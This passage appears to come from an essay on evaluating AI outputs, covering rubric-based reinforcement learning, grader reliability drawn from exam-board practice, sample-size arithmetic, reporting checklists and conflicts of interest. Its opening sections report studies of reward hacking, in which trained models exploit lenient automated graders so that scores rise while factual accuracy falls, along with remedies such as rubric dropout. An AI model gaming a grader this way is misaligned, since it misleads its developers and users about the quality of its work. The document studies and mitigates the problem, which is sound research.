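Developers also use rubrics to train models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write a rubric from a reference answer, with essential, important and optional criteria and a list of common pitfalls. In a common version of the training, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and an automated grader scores them against the rubric. Each answer then gets

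advantage = (its score − the average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose three answers score 50% and a fourth scores 60%, only because the grader judged it "well organised" for having a tidy summary at the top. The model learns to add summaries, whether or not they help the reader. A mistake like this adds some error to a score in an evaluation, but training rewards the model every time it repeats whatever caused the mistake. The score can then rise while quality stays the same or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

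Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong automated grader. At regular intervals, they had three leading AI models check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and measured the share that all three rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The most common grading mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

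Even with the strong grader, medical training made the model's answers longer and increased the number of false claims. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out.

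The checkers were also AI models, so experts would have to read some of the answers to confirm that quality fell. The checkers had matched human verdicts on individual criteria about as well as people match each other, but this agreement doesn't validate their overall preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more controlled approach, in which researchers give the training grader a known bias and watch for when the model starts to exploit it.

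In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that requires no extra grading. At each training step they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that a trick tied to one criterion wouldn't raise the score every time. All the answers to a question were still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stayed fair. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each at random half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so they also tried dropping similar criteria together.

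They tracked quality with a stronger AI judge that played no part in the training. Without the remedy, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from this judge peaked and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. These are the stronger judge's scores:

| Questions | Peak without dropout | Late in training, without dropout | Late in training, dropping about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
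| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Across three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Stopping the science training at its peak would have helped more, but the training grader's score doesn't show when the peak occurs. The stronger judge's score does show this, but that judge costs about 20 times as much.

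Mahmoud and colleagues tried a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's requirements, and in every run it peaked within 100 training steps of the checkers' highest score.

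## How to run a judged evaluation that others can repeat

Checking an automated grader against human grades only works if the human grades are sound. School exam boards have faced this problem with essays for decades. AQA, one of England's exam boards, marks about 10 million completed exam papers every summer, and its *Quality assessment* explains how it trains and checks its examiners. Most of these methods would also work for grading AI outputs.

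### Before the grading starts

The evaluator should write the brief and the acceptance standard before seeing any outputs, because it is tempting to adjust a standard to fit the results. For an article like Ho's, the standard might be that two of three editors would publish it after at most an hour of corrections. Leaving a dated copy with someone outside the project lets others confirm that the standard didn't change.

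*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers state which scores would count as evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test.

The next step is to recruit graders and test them. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reports in *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) that examiners have 20 years' teaching experience on average, but that each must still show they can mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. Someone evaluating AI outputs could give each candidate five or ten old deliverables that a panel has already graded, some with a serious planted fault. It makes sense to reject candidates who miss the fault, but not those who prefer a different style, because that would only produce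 graders who share the panel's taste.

Graders then need training on shared examples, which exam boards call standardisation. At AQA, a panel of senior examiners marks a set of students' answers, and every examiner marks the same answers. A team leader discusses any differences with the examiner, who can start only after showing they can apply the mark scheme correctly. For AI work, the examples should include good and borderline deliverables, because graders easily agree on obvious failures, as the Remote Labor Index showed.

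### Hiding the source and mixing the order

Examiners don't know who wrote an exam script or which school the student attends. Someone evaluating AI can likewise remove names from the files and mix in work by people, then ask graders to guess the source to check whether the style gives it away, as it could on GDPval.

Each grader should also get the deliverables in a different random order. Tiredness and the previous piece may still influence verdicts, but random order stops these effects from favouring one AI system.

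To rank systems, one grader should judge every system's work on a given task. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They simulated many small studies by sampling these ratings, then measured how often a second study's ranking agreed with all the significant differences in the first. For English–German translation, giving one rater all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled that rate, compared with assigning translations freely.

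### Checking the graders as they work

Exam boards also check examiners while they mark. They mix in answers, called seeds, that senior examiners have already marked. Seeds look like any other answer. At AQA, an examiner whose marks on the seeds are too far off has to stop marking and talk to the team leader.

Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). That is too few for a small evaluation, because a grader with 40 deliverables would see only two. A grader who misjudges 30% of deliverables would get both right 49% of the time. With five seeds, they would get all of them right 17% of the time.

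These checks may be better at maintaining a standard than at raising it. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking consistency in England was fairly stable from 2013 to 2017, at least on questions worth six marks.

Seeding sometimes works poorly for long essays, so AQA has two examiners mark the same essay instead. Most deliverables are more like essays than short answers, so a second grader should judge some of them without seeing the first grader's verdict.

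Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an experiment from 1964 in which four teachers marked biology essays from 290 students. The average correlation between two teachers' marks was 0.64, but it rose to 0.84 when the researchers averaged the marks in pairs. Some of that gain probably came from comparing pairs that had a teacher in common. Without overlap, the expected correlation is 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.78.

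Later studies found smaller gains. One used more than 500,000 marks from real exams and found that a second marker improved reliability only slightly. Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would help more and cost far less. AI deliverables usually have looser standards than modern exam questions, so a second marker may help more with them than with exams, but it is still cheaper to start by clarifying the brief.

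Having two people grade the same deliverables is also the only way to measure agreement. If they grade 40 deliverables and agree on 70% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 100 deliverables, it is about 9 points.

### Settling disagreements and keeping the record

The evaluator should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. At AQA, a senior examiner decides the mark when two examiners' marks differ by more than a small amount. Ofqual points out that this treats the senior examiner's mark as the closest to the truth, whereas averaging the two marks allows for reasonable disagreement between experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can hide legitimate dissent and that a single decision-maker can have too much influence.

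For open-ended tasks, I would average the verdicts when graders differ in taste and bring in a third person to check when they disagree about a fact, such as whether a spreadsheet's totals are right.

Dropping the disputed deliverables is a worse solution because it removes some of the hardest cases and makes the remaining grades look more reliable. McCaslin and colleagues include this approach in a model answer, where an imaginary evaluator excludes 7% of the questions because the graders couldn't agree. An evaluator who does this should at least also report the score with those cases included.

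The evaluator should keep the verdicts that graders gave before any discussion. On TASTE, the researchers' first scores agreed barely more often than chance, which the final labels alone wouldn't show.

Finally, the evaluator should publish the brief, the rubric, the graders' reasons and every individual grade, with an ID in place of each grader's name. Others can then try a different scoring rule or remove an unusually harsh grader without paying for new grades. They could also combine results if people in many professions ran Ho's test on their own jobs and published these records. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues released their code and the lawyers' grades. They point out that most expert-graded legal benchmarks are at least partly closed.

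### More tasks or more grades per task?

Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 grades and wants an AI system's average score on a five-point scale. The average is uncertain because tasks differ in how well the system does on them, and because graders differ about the same deliverable. If each deliverable has its own graders,

variance of the average = (task variance / tasks) + (grader variance / (tasks × graders per task))

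The standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of this variance. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points for both tasks and graders, each variance is 0.16. The evaluator could use 200 tasks with one grade each:

√(0.16/200 + 0.16/200) = 0.040

or 100 tasks with two grades each:

√(0.16/100 + 0.16/200) = 0.049

Grading half as many tasks twice each keeps the total number of grades the same, so the grader part doesn't change, but the task part doubles. Under this formula, it is therefore always better to grade more tasks once. Riley and colleagues found the same with real ratings, where rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half of them twice.

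But with only one grade per task, the evaluator can't measure agreement between graders. A good compromise is to use 160 tasks and have a second person grade 40 of them, which also takes 200 grades. The standard error rises only to 0.043.

The calculation changes if new tasks are expensive. If making a task costs C times as much as grading one deliverable, the best number of grades per task is about

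√(C × grader variance / task variance)

On GDPval, making a reference deliverable took about 3.7 times as long as a first review, so C is about 3.7. With equal variances, two grades per task would be best. If the time spent making each task is spread over seven models, however, C falls to about 0.5 and a single grade is better again.

Some evidence favours grading each item more than once. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models using seven real datasets. For a fixed budget, it found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings of more items. The formula above can't produce that result for a simple average, so the study's other measures may explain it. For example, if a majority vote decides whether each item passes, extra votes can change the verdicts. Riley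 and colleagues also caution that their advice comes from expert translators and may not apply to other graders.

Running a small pilot is safer than relying on either study. If three people grade the same 20 deliverables, the evaluator can estimate both variances before spending the rest of the budget. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark results.

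### Why more tasks can't fix a shortage of graders

The formula assumes that each deliverable has its own graders. In practice, a few people usually share all the work, and each grades every deliverable with the same severity. A harsh grader who judges 50 deliverables lowers all 50 scores. Having that person grade 500 deliverables would measure the harshness more precisely but wouldn't cancel it.

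This adds a third term to the variance:

severity variance / number of graders

Suppose the graders' general severity has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so its variance is 0.04. The other 0.12 of the grader variance comes from disagreements about particular deliverables. If the graders share the work equally and each deliverable gets one grade, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Graders | Standard error |
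|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.107 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.101 |

With four graders, grading ten times as many tasks hardly reduces the error, which cannot fall below √(0.04/4), or 0.1. Using 20 graders instead of four nearly halves the error with the same total number of grades. Many studies have too few graders by this measure. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on long AI-written texts, found a median of three graders among papers that gave a number.

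Ignoring each rater's scoring patterns across items makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that evaluations needed larger budgets to reach statistical significance when the analysis accounted for these patterns. On one dataset, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100.

A grader's severity matters much less for comparisons between systems if every grader judges all the systems equally often, because a harsh grader then lowers every system's score. Graders who share a preference, such as for long reports, can still favour one system. Riley and colleagues also weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. Rescaling helps with rankings, but it can't show whether the work is good enough for a client, because it removes the difference between strict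 and lenient graders without showing which are right.

### What the checklists ask for, and who follows them

Several groups have published checklists for evaluations, and a few studies have measured what researchers report. Most of these studies cover work published before the checklists, so they show how much reporting needs to improve but not whether the checklists work.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They recommend that developers:

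- define the ability they want to measure;
- avoid measuring other abilities by accident;
- choose representative tasks;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for tasks leaking into training data;
- report statistical uncertainty;
- analyse the errors models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

If people do the grading, developers should also describe the graders and report how much their ratings varied. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% gave evidence of validity. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers who read the same paper had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.524.

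In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many graders they used, the graders' qualifications and affiliations, and how they recruited them. The report should state whether the grading was blind, how many people graded each item, how closely they agreed and how they settled disagreements. For an automated grader, developers should name the model, show an example prompt and state whether they compared its grades with those of experts. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can meet it if the report describes the test fully.

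Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied this standard to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies fell short on the same seven criteria, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. The reports came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues helped write the standard, but they gave the companies a chance to object to the findings.

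Mei and colleagues provide the best evidence about human grading. They checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 against 20 criteria and gave credit for any mention. They expected most studies to report about 15 or 16 of the criteria, but the median paper reported 7.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which qualities the graders judged | 98% |
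| Number of items graded | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Instructions to graders | About 50% |
| Agreement between graders | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | About 30% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of the grades | 22% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

None of the papers had calculated beforehand how many items they needed. Nobody else can repeat the grading without the instructions, though missing information doesn't prove that the grading was poor.

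There is separate guidance on human baselines, the scores that people get on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues that recommends standards for these baselines, and repeat the complaint that some reports describe scores as "above human average" without stating how expert the humans were. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to describe the people, how they took part and any differences between their test and the AI's. Differences in time matter because an expert with a week may do far better than one with an hour. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports, mostly against its own list of fields, such as recruitment and screen details. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

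Government guidance has concentrated on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, also focuses on these tests and treats expert assessment as a separate method. The exam boards' procedures are more useful for managing human graders.

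### Open tasks leak, and private tasks are hard to check

Outsiders can't properly check private tasks, such as FrontierCode's, but if the evaluator publishes the tasks, later models may be trained on them. If the evaluator also publishes the rubric and the graders' reasons, developers can train a model to satisfy those particular graders.

Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some tasks for later tests. An evaluator with 200 tasks could publish 50 and keep 150 private. If a new model improves much more on the published tasks than on the private ones, leakage is a likely explanation. But with pass rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 16 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

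Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example question carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark and still shows readers what the test involves. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that, if even one question is too sensitive to publish, evaluators could show the details to an independent organisation, which then confirms in the report what it saw. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle images. Both arrangements require the public to trust the outside organisation.

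A reasonable schedule would be to publish the method, the grades and one example task immediately, then release the private tasks, rubrics and reasons when new tasks replace them. Others could then check the old results in full, though only after a delay.

### Paying for experts without buying the verdict

Expert time is the main cost. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement, although much of it was unpaid. The cost per judgement is low partly because the lawyers worked so fast. Automated graders cost less, but people still have to regrade a sample of each new model's work.

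The developer whose model is being tested often pays for the evaluation. Exam boards also pay their examiners, but a regulator oversees the boards and the examiners don't know whose work they are marking. A developer may choose the graders, write their instructions and decide whether to publish the result, so it can influence the outcome even if every grader is honest. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

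They ask developers to disclose the graders' affiliations and the developer's role in creating the test. Disclosure lets readers know about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

A stronger arrangement would be for the developer to pay an outside evaluator a fixed fee, with a commitment to publish the results whatever they are. The evaluator would choose the graders, mix the model's work with work by competing models and people, and reveal who made what only after all the grading was finished. The evaluator might still want the developer's business next year, so a second organisation should regrade a random sample.

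Academic studies can have conflicts of interest too. Mei and colleagues found that, of the papers that described their graders, 13% had used their own authors. The team behind *JudgmentBench* includes employees of Harvey and Snorkel AI, the companies that supplied the rubrics and most of the lawyers. The results are not especially favourable to Harvey's rubrics, though, and anyone who suspects bias can reanalyse the published grades.
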